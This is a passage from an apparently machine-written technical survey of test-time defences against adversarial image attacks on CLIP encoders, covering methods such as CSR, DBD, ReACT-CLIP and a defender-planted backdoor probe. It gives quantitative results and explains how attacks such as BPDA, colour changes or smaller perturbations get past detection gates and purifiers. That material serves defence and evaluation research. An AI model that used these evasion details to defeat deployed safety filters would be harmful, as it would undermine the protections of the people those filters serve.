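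Nie and colleagues measured how the energy of the adversarial gradient (its squared size) divides between low and mid-to-high frequencies. Mid-to-high frequencies held 89% to 90% of the energy for three CLIP encoders with 224-pixel inputs, and 95% for one with 336-pixel inputs. They conclude that CLIP relies disproportionately on mid-to-high frequencies, which gives attackers a shortcut.

These percentages are less striking than they look, because most of the spectrum is mid-to-high frequency. Frequencies within a radius of 40 make up 10.0% of the spectrum for a 224-pixel image and 4.5% for a 336-pixel image. If the team put the cutoff there, a gradient spread evenly over all frequencies would have 90.0% and 95.5% of its energy above it, almost exactly what they measured. With a cutoff of 30, the low frequencies would hold nearly twice the energy that an even spread would give them. Attacks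 may therefore use higher frequencies mainly because there are more of them.

The defence works under either explanation because most of a photograph's energy is in the low frequencies. A Gaussian filter of radius 40 keeps most of the photograph but removes about 90% of the energy of a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies, which cuts the perturbation's typical size to about a third.

The paper also argues theoretically that consistency under filtering conflicts with a successful attack. Let $G$ be the filter, $P = I - G$ the operation that keeps only the fine detail, and $J$ the encoder's matrix of derivatives. To a first approximation, filtering causes a squared embedding difference of $\|JPx\|^2$. Nie and colleagues compute the inner product of the attack $\delta$ with the direction that reduces this difference fastest. It is $-\|JP\delta\|^2$, which is negative, so restoring consistency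 opposes the attack.

The derivation leaves out a term, $-\langle JPx_{\text{clean}},\, JP\delta\rangle$, which comes from the clean image's fine detail. The sign is certain only if the attack's detail moves the embedding more than the image's own detail does. That is plausible for most photographs, but less so for classes that differ mainly in texture.

### CSR step by step

With the published settings, CSR handles an incoming image $x$ as follows:

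1. Filter the image with radius 40 to obtain $x_{\text{low}}$.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between $f(x)$ and $f(x_{\text{low}})$. If it is at least 0.85, return the image unchanged.
3. Otherwise, start from a perturbation $\delta = 0$ and take three steps of projected gradient ascent, each of size 2/255 and within a budget of 4/255, on the objective below.
4. Return the version of the image with the highest objective value.

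The objective is

$$L(\delta) = \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{low}})\big) - \lambda \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),$$

and the pseudocode uses $\lambda = 1$. The first term attracts the embedding to that of the filtered image, and the second repels it from where it started. At $\delta = 0$ the repulsion has no gradient, for the same reason as in a label-free attack, so attraction alone determines the first step.

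The pseudocode and the formulas differ slightly on the last step. Taken literally, the pseudocode discards the third step's output, because the loop scores each version of the image before changing it and never scores the last one. The formula for choosing the best version does include the third step's output.

Together, the two terms steer the image towards a point well beyond the filtered embedding. If $u$, $a$ and $b$ are the unit-length embeddings of the corrected, filtered and original images, the objective with $\lambda = 1$ equals $u \cdot (a - b)$, which is highest when $u$ points in the direction of $a - b$. For example, if the similarity between $a$ and $b$ is 0.8, they are 37 degrees apart. The objective is then −0.2 at the original embedding and 0.2 at the filtered one, but it rises to a maximum of 0.63 at 108 degrees from the original. The small budget and the few steps presumably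 stop the image long before that.

Going beyond the filtered embedding appears essential. The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of four versions of CSR under PGD at 1/255 on the ViT-B/16 encoder. The last column is the average across groups, weighted by the number of datasets in each.

| Version | General objects | Fine-grained | Scenes | Special domains | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion only | 44.7 | 33.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 35.5 |
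| Attraction only | 51.6 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 23.3 | 36.2 |
| Both, last version | 68.5 | 65.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 57.5 |
| Both, best version | 69.8 | 65.3 | 44.6 | 40.3 | 58.1 |

Attraction alone is hardly better than classifying the blurred image directly, which reached 34.5% in the same tests. This is to be expected, because attraction's optimum is the blurred image's embedding, including any errors that the blur and the remaining perturbation cause. Repulsion alone has the weaknesses of TTC. Combining the two gains more than 21 points over either alone, and choosing the best version instead of the last adds less than one point.

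### The gate and the main results

The similarity in step 2 separates clean from attacked images well. The area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.95 on each of 15 datasets and was mostly between 0.98 and 0.99. This is the probability that a random attacked image has a lower similarity than a random clean one. The exact threshold matters little, at least on the encoder for which the team reports this comparison. Raising it from 0.78 to 0.86 lowered clean accuracy from 63.7% to 62.5%, while robust accuracy stayed within a 1.1-point range.

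CSR leaves most clean images unchanged, so its average clean accuracy is 62.9%, close to plain CLIP's 63.6%. Against ten-step PGD at 1/255, its average robust accuracy is 58.1%, compared with 51.2% for R-TPT, the next-best defence tested, and 24.5% for TTC. Its reported lead is larger under APGD. CSR also takes less than a tenth of R-TPT's time per image.

CSR's lead over R-TPT varies by dataset. R-TPT is 2 to 6 points more robust on four datasets of everyday objects and pets (STL10, Caltech101, Caltech256 and Oxford Pets). CSR gains most on car models, aircraft, scenes, satellite images and naming countries. CSR's robust accuracy exceeds its clean accuracy on four datasets, and capping those four robust scores at their clean values would lower its average robust accuracy to 56.9%.

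CSR's results also depend on the encoder. On the large ViT-L/14, it reaches 64.6% robust accuracy, 4.2 points above R-TPT. On ViT-B/32, it reaches only 40.6%, 3.0 points above R-TPT but 3.1 below the fine-tuned FARE encoder, although FARE's clean accuracy is almost 15 points lower. CSR's clean accuracy on ViT-B/32 exactly matches plain CLIP's on several datasets. The weak robust accuracy may be because the threshold of 0.85 is too low for this encoder, so the gate passes many attacked images along with the clean ones.

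### Segmentation and language models

Because CSR returns an image, Nie and colleagues could also test it on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and on two models that describe images in words. They compared CSR with TTC, which also returns an image.

| Task | No attack | Attacked | With TTC | With CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation with CLIP | 37.7 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 37.5 |
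| LLaVA, captions | 100.0 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA, questions | 100.0 | 22.6 | 27.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, captions | not given | 18.0 | 21.0 | 57.0 |

The first row gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their union, and the other rows give accuracy. The segmentation attack had a budget of 4/255 and pushed the embedding away from its clean position. CSR undid essentially all the damage on 3,000 images.

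The attacks on the language models used a much larger budget, 16/255. The LLaVA test used 300 images attacked with V-Attack, which targets one object in each picture, and a language model judged whether the attack had succeeded. V-Attack computed the perturbations on the same type of CLIP encoder that LLaVA contains. Qwen2.5-VL has its own image encoder, so the perturbations for it were computed on a group of substitute models. CSR recovers a little over half of LLaVA's lost accuracy. If it kept its usual budget of 4/255, it could not have cancelled a 16/255 perturbation pixel by pixel, so the recovery must come from moving the embedding.

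On unattacked images, CSR cost LLaVA about one point of accuracy, and TTC cost it more than 12.

### Colour changes pass through the filter

CSR assumes that blurring removes much of the attack, and one test of this on ImageNet used a patch attack. The attack changes only a square of 32 × 32 pixels in one corner, about 2% of the image, but is not limited to small changes there. Plain CLIP's accuracy fell to zero, while CSR's was 57.3% and TTC's was 30.0%. Nie and colleagues explain that the filter suppresses most of the patch's signal and leaves the rest of the picture reliable.

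A colour attack instead adjusts the curves that map old red, green and blue values to new ones, as a photo filter does. It reduced plain CLIP's accuracy to 2.2%, which CSR raised only to 3.7% and TTC to 6.4%. Every patch of similar colour changes in the same way, so the altered colours cover large areas and survive blurring. The filtered image then has the same misleading colours as the original, and CSR moves towards a target that the attacker has already corrupted. The gate probably fails too, because blurring such an image should change its embedding no more than blurring a clean one would.

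A destination computed without the incoming image would avoid this contamination. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the CSR paper, computes one in advance. It records how an intermediate layer of the encoder responds to clean ImageNet images and finds the subspace that captures most of those responses. A correction then takes two steps away from the image's current embedding, as in TTC, and one step that moves the layer's response towards the clean subspace.

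This destination is the same for every image, so it can move an attacked image of a cat towards the region of clean images but contains no information that the image shows a cat. The method reached 52.3% robust accuracy over the 16 datasets, 5.8 points less than CSR with the same encoder and kind of attack. The two methods also detect attacks differently. Wang and colleagues do so by editing one of the encoder's weight matrices, so their defence changes the published model.

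### The direction that altered copies share

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, applied many kinds of alteration to copies of the same image. They found that the copies' embeddings shift in a common direction if the image has been attacked and scatter if it is clean. Su and Balogh use the same pattern in ATAC.

DBD turns this observation into a correction:

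1. Make 31 altered copies: 16 random crops with resizing and flipping, six copies with Gaussian noise, three reduced to 3-bit colour, three compressed as JPEG files and three blurred by different filters.
2. Classify each copy with CLIP and keep the 16 with the lowest entropy.
3. Subtract the original embedding $f_0$ from each of their embeddings $f_i$ and average the 16 displacements to obtain $\bar d$.
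4. Compute the directional-bias score, the average cosine similarity between the separate displacements and $\bar d$:

$$S = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} \cos(f_i - f_0,\ \bar d).$$

5. If $S$ is above 0.8, classify the embedding $f_0 + 2.5\,\bar d$. Otherwise, classify $f_0 + \bar d$, which is the average of the 16 copies.

For 16 displacements of equal length, the score is 0.25 if they are all at right angles to each other, and it reaches 0.8 when their average pairwise cosine similarity is about 0.62. An image that is likely clean is still changed, but only by the kind of averaging that TTE performs.

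The correction is multiplied by 2.5 because no copy removes the whole attack. Suppose an attack has moved the embedding 10 units and the copies undo 4 of them on average. Moving the embedding to the copies' average leaves it 6 units from its clean position, while moving it 2.5 times as far returns it exactly. If the copies undo 6 units, the same factor moves the embedding 15 units, which is 5 units past its clean position on the side opposite the attack. If the attack pushed the embedding directly away from the correct class, this overshoot leaves it closer to that class than the clean image was.

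Liu and colleagues checked the estimated direction $\bar d$ against the clean images, which a defender would not have. On five datasets, the cosine similarity between $\bar d$ and the direction to the clean embedding averaged between 0.94 and 0.96. With the centre of the correct class as the target, it was between 0.89 and 0.93. This is direct evidence that the estimated direction is right for PGD attacks on plain CLIP. It is also relevant to the puzzle in ATAC's formulas, which point away from the altered views. DBD has the opposite sign, and a similarity of 0.95 means that reversing it would move the embedding almost directly away from the clean one.

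### DBD's results and what produces them

The attacks in the table are PGD on plain CLIP. They use 100 steps at 4/255 on the two ViT encoders and 10 steps at 1/255 on the ResNet-50. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder | Datasets | Clean, plain CLIP | Clean, DBD | Robust, R-TPT | Robust, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10 specialised | 60.1 | 60.0 | 46.8 | 87.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 10 specialised | 63.7 | 64.1 | 38.1 | 91.3 |
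| ViT-B/16 | 10 specialised | 67.9 | 67.8 | 43.2 | 93.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet and 4 variants | 62.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 | 97.7 |

DBD lowers the clean accuracy of ViT-B/16 on EuroSAT's satellite photographs from 55.7% to 44.9%. The clean averages remain stable because small gains on other datasets offset this one large loss.

As with ATAC, DBD's robust accuracy is far above its clean accuracy, apparently because the attack uses the correct label and so reveals the class. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving PGD the class that CLIP predicts for the clean image instead of the true one. On six datasets with ViT-B/16, DBD's average robust accuracy was then 66.8%, slightly below the clean accuracy of 67.5%, while R-TPT reached 51.3%. With true labels at 4/255, DBD's average on these datasets is 92.4%. The paper gives the budget of the predicted-label attack as 4/255 in one place and 1/255 in another,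 so DBD's two averages may not be strictly comparable. The lower average is more useful, and it is still impressive for a defence tested against an attack on plain CLIP.

The ablation separates the alterations from the step beyond their average. These figures are averages over all 15 datasets and three attack settings.

| Alterations | Step beyond the average? | Threshold? | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
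|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 60.6% | 0.0% |
| All 31 | No | No | 61.5% | 34.8% |
| All 31 | Yes | No | 58.9% | 92.1% |
| All 31 | Yes | Yes | 61.2% | 91.7% |
| Crops and flips only | Yes | No | 53.0% | 91.2% |
| JPEG only | Yes | No | 55.7% | 88.4% |
| Blurring only | Yes | No | 43.9% | 87.3% |
| Noise only | Yes | No | 36.1% | 85.5% |
| 3-bit colour only | Yes | No | 24.1% | 82.4% |

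Altering the image in almost any way reveals the direction of the attack. Most of the measured robustness comes from extending the step, which adds 57 points. Similarly, CSR's combination of attraction and repulsion improved on attraction alone. Using a variety of copies mainly protects clean images, because a single alteration has its own bias. For example, reducing a photograph to eight levels per colour channel shifts its embedding in a consistent direction even without an attack, and extending that shift makes the prediction wrong. The threshold then recovers another 2.3 points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

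DBD corrects the embedding without producing a repaired image, and it uses the class probabilities to choose its copies. CSR is therefore easier to place in front of a captioning model.

### How far to move

The right step length depends on the attack. Liu and colleagues chose the factor of 2.5 and the threshold of 0.8 using ImageNet's validation images. They lowered the threshold to 0.6 for their tests with other attacks and doubled the factor to 5 for a one-step gradient attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack in advance can't make these adjustments.

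In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) varied the noise strength in defences like AOM, which move an embedding towards or beyond the average of several noisy copies. They kept the step length fixed. Weak attacks needed little noise for the best recovery, and stronger ones needed progressively more. Strong noise also lowered clean accuracy and could overcorrect for weak attacks, so no single noise strength worked well across attack budgets.

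ReACT-CLIP therefore sets the noise for each image. It measures how far the embedding moves under weak noise, $d_{\text{low}}$, and under strong noise, $d_{\text{high}}$, and computes

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}, \qquad \sigma = 0.03 + 0.042\, r,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the copies. This uses false stability as a scale instead of a yes-or-no test, since $r$ tends to rise with the attack's budget. An image with $r = 1$ receives noise of 0.072, or about 18 of the 255 levels, and one with $r = 4$ receives 0.198, or about 50 levels.

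Malik and colleagues report that robust accuracy over 12 datasets stays near 60% as the budget of ten-step PGD grows from 1/255 to 16/255. They fitted the formula for $\sigma$ to only four points, one per PGD budget, all from a single dataset, Caltech256. All four attacks targeted plain CLIP, so the fitted line may not give the right correction for an attack that responds differently to noise.

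## Deciding which images to correct

Corrections that restore accuracy on attacked images tend to reduce it on clean ones, so most recent defences first decide whether an image needs correcting. *Beyond False Stability* measures how much this decision matters, using TTC's five-step counterattack on a ViT-L/14 encoder and eight datasets. Plain CLIP classified 76.1% of clean images correctly, but only 0.01% after 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Counterattacking every image raised robust accuracy to 70.9% but cut clean accuracy to 21.3%.

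### A score and a threshold

A gate computes a score $s(x)$ from the incoming image and compares it with a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the defended system's answer} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \theta, \\ \text{plain CLIP's answer} & \text{if } s(x) < \theta. \end{cases}$$

The inequalities are reversed for scores that attacks lower, such as TTC's measure of drift under weak noise and CSR's measure of similarity to a blurred copy.

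The detection rate is the share of attacked images that the gate sends for correction, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it sends. Plain CLIP misclassifies almost every attacked image, so it normally gets the ones the gate misses wrong. Robust accuracy is therefore roughly the detection rate multiplied by the correction's success rate on detected images. The loss of clean accuracy is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the drop in accuracy that correction causes on the flagged clean images. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and only a better score can improve one without worsening the other.

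### Drift under strong noise

TTC treats an unusually small drift under weak noise as a sign of attack. *Beyond False Stability* argues that this is a poor signal, because attacked images drift only slightly less than clean ones under weak noise. Under strong uniform or Gaussian noise, attacked images drift much further than clean ones, and strong changes of colour or geometry have the same effect. Even with its gate at the best setting found in the paper, TTC counterattacked more than a quarter of the clean images.

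The proposed gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 to the image and corrects the image if its embedding moves by more than 0.85. If the embeddings have unit length, as the size of the threshold suggests, this distance corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees. Replacing TTC's gate with this one raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and barely changed robust accuracy, which went from 69.7% to 69.6%.

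Robust accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than when TTC counterattacked every image, so the gate must have caught about 98% of the attacked images that the counterattack could repair. It left 90.3% of clean images alone. Counterattacking the other 9.7% lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points, a net loss of about 30 correct predictions per 100 flagged images, compared with 55 per 100 when TTC counterattacked all clean images. The loss is probably smaller because the gate flags many difficult images that CLIP had already misclassified, and counterattacking those cannot lower accuracy further.

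The team chose the threshold by trying a range of values with a simpler correction that only adds noise of up to 48/255. They kept the value with the highest average of clean and robust accuracy on the eight datasets they also used for their main results, so those results may be slightly optimistic. The gain on ImageNet and four of its variants is better evidence, because the team didn't use those datasets to choose the threshold. On them, the new gate raised TTC's average of clean and robust accuracy from 56.1% to 66.2%.

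### Comparing weak and strong noise

Some clean images have embeddings that move a lot under any noise, so a gate based only on drift under strong noise may misclassify them as attacked. To address this, Brahma and Biswas's 2026 paper, *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, introduces Defend-CLIP, which scores each image by the increase in drift from weak to strong noise, divided by the drift under weak noise. ReACT-CLIP later adopted this ratio, $r(x)$.

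Suppose a clean image drifts by 0.40 under weak noise and 0.50 under strong noise, while an attacked image drifts by 0.20 and 0.45. Judged by strong-noise drift alone, the clean image looks more suspicious. But dividing the increase in drift by the weak-noise drift gives 0.25 for the clean image and 1.25 for the attacked one, so any threshold between these values separates them.

If the ratio exceeds the threshold, Defend-CLIP moves the embedding past the average of several noisy copies, as AOM does. Malik and colleagues tested this correction on 12 datasets with ViT-B/32, both without the gate and with it set to a threshold of 0.35. Plain CLIP had a clean accuracy of 66.5%. The correction lowered this to 50.6% without the gate and 62.7% with it. But the gate also reduced robust accuracy against PGD at 1/255 from 55.9% to 47.4%, because it missed some of the attacked images.

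This loss is clear on CIFAR-10. Correcting every image gave 72.7% robust accuracy, and the gate detected 70.3% of the attacks. Multiplying the two gives 51%, close to the 49.1% robust accuracy measured with the gate.

Brahma and Biswas acknowledge that the scores of clean and attacked images overlap. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell across their datasets.

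### Whether to correct and how strongly

Defend-CLIP applies the same correction to every image that passes its threshold. ReACT-CLIP makes two separate decisions. The ratio $r(x)$ sets the strength of the correction, and a combined score decides whether to apply it:

$$s(x) = r(x) + J(x), \qquad J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + p').$$

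$p$ contains CLIP's class probabilities for the image, and $p'$ contains its probabilities for a copy with a mild geometric change, blur, noise and colour change. $J$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. It is zero if the two predictions are identical and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. The threshold is 0.7.

For example, Defend-CLIP's threshold of 0.35 would flag an image with a ratio of 0.45. If the altered copy gets the same class probabilities as the original, ReACT-CLIP's score stays at 0.45 and the image goes through unchanged. If CLIP instead gives the original 98% dog and 2% cat, but the copy 30% dog and 70% cat, $J$ is 0.30. This raises the score to 0.75, and ReACT-CLIP corrects the image.

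Malik and colleagues compared the two gates on images that plain CLIP classifies correctly. The first two columns of figures show the share of clean images that each gate left alone, and the last two show the share of images attacked at 1/255 that each gate detected.

| Dataset | Clean, $r$ only | Clean, $r + J$ | Attacked, $r$ only | Attacked, $r + J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 99.0% | 70.3% | 90.5% |
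| EuroSAT | 85.9% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 83.7% |
| DTD (textures) | 72.9% | 95.4% | 92.7% | 88.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 46.6% | 89.9% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| Oxford Pets | 32.5% | 87.4% | 94.5% | 97.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.2% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 93.2% |

The combined score also has a higher threshold, which on its own would lower both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. But both rates improve on average, so the second signal must add information. The share of all clean images that ReACT-CLIP corrects may be higher than the rate in the table, since the images that CLIP misclassifies are probably less stable.

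The team's ablation separates the effects of the two decisions. Adding $J$ raised clean accuracy from 62.5% to 65.4% and robust accuracy at 1/255 from 53.8% to 58.5%, but lowered robust accuracy by less than a point at larger budgets. Adjusting the strength matters most against large perturbations. With the drift-only gate, replacing Defend-CLIP's fixed correction with an adjusted one raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 10.6% to 60.5%.

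Malik and colleagues credit that gain to choosing a noise level for each image. But they also lengthened the step from 1.2 to 2.0 times the distance to the average of the noisy copies. With the shorter step, ReACT-CLIP kept only 40.2%, so the longer step accounts for about 20 of the 50 points.

### A probe inside the encoder

The gates above compare an image with altered copies of itself. Backdoor as Probe (BaP), the method of Wang and colleagues, looks instead for a known trace of attacks inside the encoder. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model respond in a chosen way to a trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here the defender plants one whose trigger is the change that attacks cause in the encoder's activations:

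1. Attack 1,000 ImageNet images with PGD at 1/255, and record the vector $h$ that enters one weight matrix $W$ in the sixth layer, for both the clean and the attacked versions.
2. Average the differences between attacked and clean vectors. Project this average shift onto directions along which clean images have little activity, giving the most weight to the quietest ones, and scale the result to a vector $t$ of length 5.
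3. Choose an output direction along which clean images also produce little activity. The team derives it from the text embedding of an arbitrary phrase, such as "a white teapot", and scales it to a vector $y$ of length 40.
4. Replace $W$ with $W' = W + y\,t^\top / \|t\|^2$, so that any activity along $t$ adds a response along $y$.

The score is the size of the layer's output along $y$. With $\hat y$ and $\hat t$ as the unit vectors in these directions, the published settings give

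$$p(x) = \hat y^\top W' h(x) = \hat y^\top W h(x) + 8\, \hat t^\top h(x).$$

BaP corrects the image if this score is at least 1.93. The first term is small for clean images by design, so the score is roughly eight times the activity along $\hat t$. A defender could measure that activity without editing the model. The edit amplifies the signal but adds no information about whether the image has been attacked.

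The probe needs no class labels at test time and uses the same threshold for all 16 datasets. On STL-10, the scores of clean and attacked images overlapped heavily before the edit. After the edit, the scores of clean images stayed near zero, while those of attacked images were much higher.

The reported running times give an indirect estimate of the detection rates. Checking an image takes 3.56 milliseconds, and correcting it takes another 53.94. Clean images took 3.75 milliseconds on average and attacked ones 57.37. These averages imply that BaP corrected about 0.4% of the clean images and 99.8% of the attacked ones.

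Those rates are probably worse across the whole benchmark. In the team's ablation, leaving out the steps that push an image away from its current embedding raised average clean accuracy from 61.1% to 62.3%. Since these steps affect only flagged images, the gate must have flagged at least 1.2% of clean images, three times the estimate from the running times.

The probe also responds to attacks other than the one used to build it. On ImageNet at 4/255, BaP kept between 34.6% and 42.4% accuracy against seven combinations of attack and objective. These included targeted and label-free attacks, and all seven were run against plain CLIP.

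### How thresholds shift

A fixed threshold can suit one dataset and fail on another. With the drift-only gate in the table above, a threshold of 0.35 left 97.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images alone but only 32.5% of clean pet photographs. It was also too high to catch many weak attacks on CIFAR-10, so no single value would suit both datasets. Brahma and Biswas report similarly uneven losses in clean accuracy. Defend-CLIP lost 3.5 points on average over 15 datasets, but more than 11 on Food101 and EuroSAT. BaP's losses at its fixed threshold ranged from almost nothing on several datasets to 6.4 points on Stanford Cars.

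The encoder also matters. CSR's threshold seemed too low for ViT-B/32. On adversarially trained encoders, the drift signal largely disappears. *Beyond False Stability* found that clean and attacked images drift by nearly the same amount in FARE and in DeltaCLIP, a model trained adversarially at much larger scale. No threshold can separate them, so a defender cannot simply combine a drift gate with adversarial fine-tuning. BaP depends on the encoder in a different way, because its robust accuracy varies strongly with the layer it edits. Layer 6 worked best, and earlier or later layers did considerably worse.

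Larger perturbations are easier to detect. Malik and colleagues found that ReACT-CLIP's gate caught 93.2% of attacks at 1/255 and 99.8% at 4/255. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered robust accuracy at 1/255 from 60.6% to 53.3% but hardly changed it at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, Defend-CLIP's robust accuracy was 49.1% at 1/255 and 70.1% at 4/255. As with ATAC, an attacker allowed the larger budget can still use a smaller perturbation, so Defend-CLIP's true robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 49.1%. The attacker can do this without knowing the gate's score, and could also target that score directly.

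### When attacks are rare

Detection rates are of little use for judging a gate's practical value unless one also knows how often attacks occur. Suppose a gate detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean images, and that 1% of queries are attacks. Out of 10,000 queries, the gate flags 95 of the 100 attacked images and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so 84% of the 590 images it sends for correction are clean.

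The effect on accuracy depends on how much damage the correction does. Assume that plain CLIP classifies 64% of clean images correctly and no attacked ones, and that correction lowers accuracy on the flagged clean images from 64% to 44% but classifies 60% of the detected attacked images correctly. Overall clean accuracy then falls by only one point, to 63%. But that drop adds 99 errors on clean images, while the defence corrects 57 errors on attacked ones, so the system makes 42 more errors than plain CLIP. Without a gate, it would add 1,980 errors on clean images and correct 60 on attacked ones.

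If a defence loses $L$ points of clean accuracy and gains $G$ points of robust accuracy, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked queries exceeds

$$\pi^* = \frac{L}{L + G}.$$

In the example, this break-even rate is 1.7% with the gate and 25% without it. The table applies the formula to the published results. The TTC rows use PGD with 100 steps at 4/255, and the others use 10 steps at 1/255. The encoders and datasets also differ, so the TTC rows are comparable only with each other, as are the Defend-CLIP and ReACT-CLIP rows.

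| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, no gate | 54.8 | 70.9 | 43.6% |
| TTC, its own gate | 14.4 | 69.7 | 17.1% |
| TTC, strong-noise gate | 2.9 | 69.6 | 4.0% |
| Defend-CLIP | 3.8 | 44.0 | 8.0% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 1.1 | 55.1 | 2.0% |
| Backdoor as Probe | 2.5 | 51.3 | 4.6% |

These rates are for attacks that target plain CLIP. A stronger attack would reduce the gain and raise the break-even rate. The rates also give every error equal weight, which may not suit an operator filtering prohibited images. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, ReACT-CLIP's break-even rate falls from 2.0% to about 0.2%.

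The attack rate should therefore influence the choice of threshold. *Beyond False Stability* maximises the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, which amounts to assuming that half of all queries are attacks. Based on ReACT-CLIP's threshold sweep, its adopted threshold of 0.7 would give an overall accuracy of 65.3% if 1% of queries were attacks at 1/255, slightly below plain CLIP's 65.9%. A threshold of 1.0 catches fewer attacks but would give 66.2%.

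## Purification with diffusion models and in CLIP's embedding space

Most of the corrections described so far are computed from the incoming image, which the attacker has already altered. Purification with a diffusion model uses a second network, trained on clean images to learn what they look like. CLIPure applies this idea to CLIP's embeddings. Its reported robust accuracies were close to plain CLIP's clean accuracy, but corrected attacks reduced them to almost zero.

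### DiffPure and the amount of noise

A diffusion model is a network that removes noise from images. Its training adds Gaussian noise of many strengths to clean images and teaches the network to predict that noise. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, the model can generate new pictures. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model as a defence:

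1. Mix the incoming image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the timestep $t$ grows.
2. Run the diffusion model from $t$ back to 0, removing some of the noise at each step.
3. Give the result to the unchanged classifier.

The defender has to choose $t$. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes the image's content. Adding more noise to the attacked and clean images makes them more alike, so their denoised versions should also be more alike.

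The usual picture is that the noise drowns the perturbation, but this is true only of single pixels. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, or 64 of the 255 levels, and the attack changes every value by 8 levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the l2 norm of the perturbation is $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. Someone who had both the clean and the attacked image could tell which of them the noisy one came from with probability

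$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.74}{2 \times 0.25}\right) \approx 99.97\%.$$

Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range from black to white, would reduce this only to 81%. The perturbation survives the noise, so DiffPure works only if the denoiser fails to reproduce it. The denoiser is likely to fail if the pattern was made just to fool a classifier, since such a pattern resembles nothing in its training images. This is less certain if the attacker has also fitted the pattern to the denoiser.

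*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purifiers rarely restore the original clean image. More often, they weaken the perturbation by smoothing it into a consistent direction.

ReACT-CLIP chose a noise level for each image, but doing so may not help a diffusion purifier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web-shop pages that an AI agent reads. Robustness came from the overall noise level, and estimating the level from each input did not add any.

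DiffPure has two weaknesses that its designers acknowledge. Its running time grows with $t$, which rules out real-time use, and it cannot repair colour changes, which also defeated CSR.

### How later attacks lowered DiffPure's robustness

*DiffPure* tested its defence against attacks on the whole system. It computed gradients through the denoising with the adjoint method, which avoids storing every intermediate image, and reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered this to 46.9%. *ADBM* (2024) lowered it to 45.8%, compared with 51.1% under the best earlier evaluation practice.

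The long chain of denoising steps makes such attacks difficult. Gradients can vanish or explode along the chain, storing the steps takes a lot of memory, and the noise differs on every run. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies randomness and the resources needed to compute full gradients as the main obstacles to reliable testing.

A common shortcut is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attacker runs the purifier normally on the forward pass but computes gradients as if its output equalled its input. This is a good approximation for a blur or JPEG compression, which change an image little. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, diffusion purifiers alter even clean images substantially, so the shortcut gives poor gradients. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, list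 81.4% robust accuracy under BPDA and 51.3% under PGD with an estimated gradient through the purifier.

### CLIPure's two objectives

Pixel diffusion is also hard to combine with zero-shot classification, because the diffusion model must handle any kind of image users send. A version of DiffPure built on the image decoder of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, reached 31.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.9% for plain CLIP.

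In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) purify the embedding instead. They estimated the likelihood of clean and attacked images under several models and found that the two distributions differ by several orders of magnitude more in CLIP's shared space than in pixel space. A purifier that moves embeddings towards higher likelihood should therefore have a clearer signal to follow.

CLIPure needs an estimate of $\log p(z)$, the log-likelihood of an image embedding $z$. CLIPure-Diff gets it from the part of DALL-E 2 that generates CLIP image embeddings from text. It adds noise $\epsilon$ to the embedding, and the model $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts that noise. The smaller the error, the likelier the embedding:

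$$\log p(z) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, b) - \epsilon\big\|_2^2 + \text{constant}.$$

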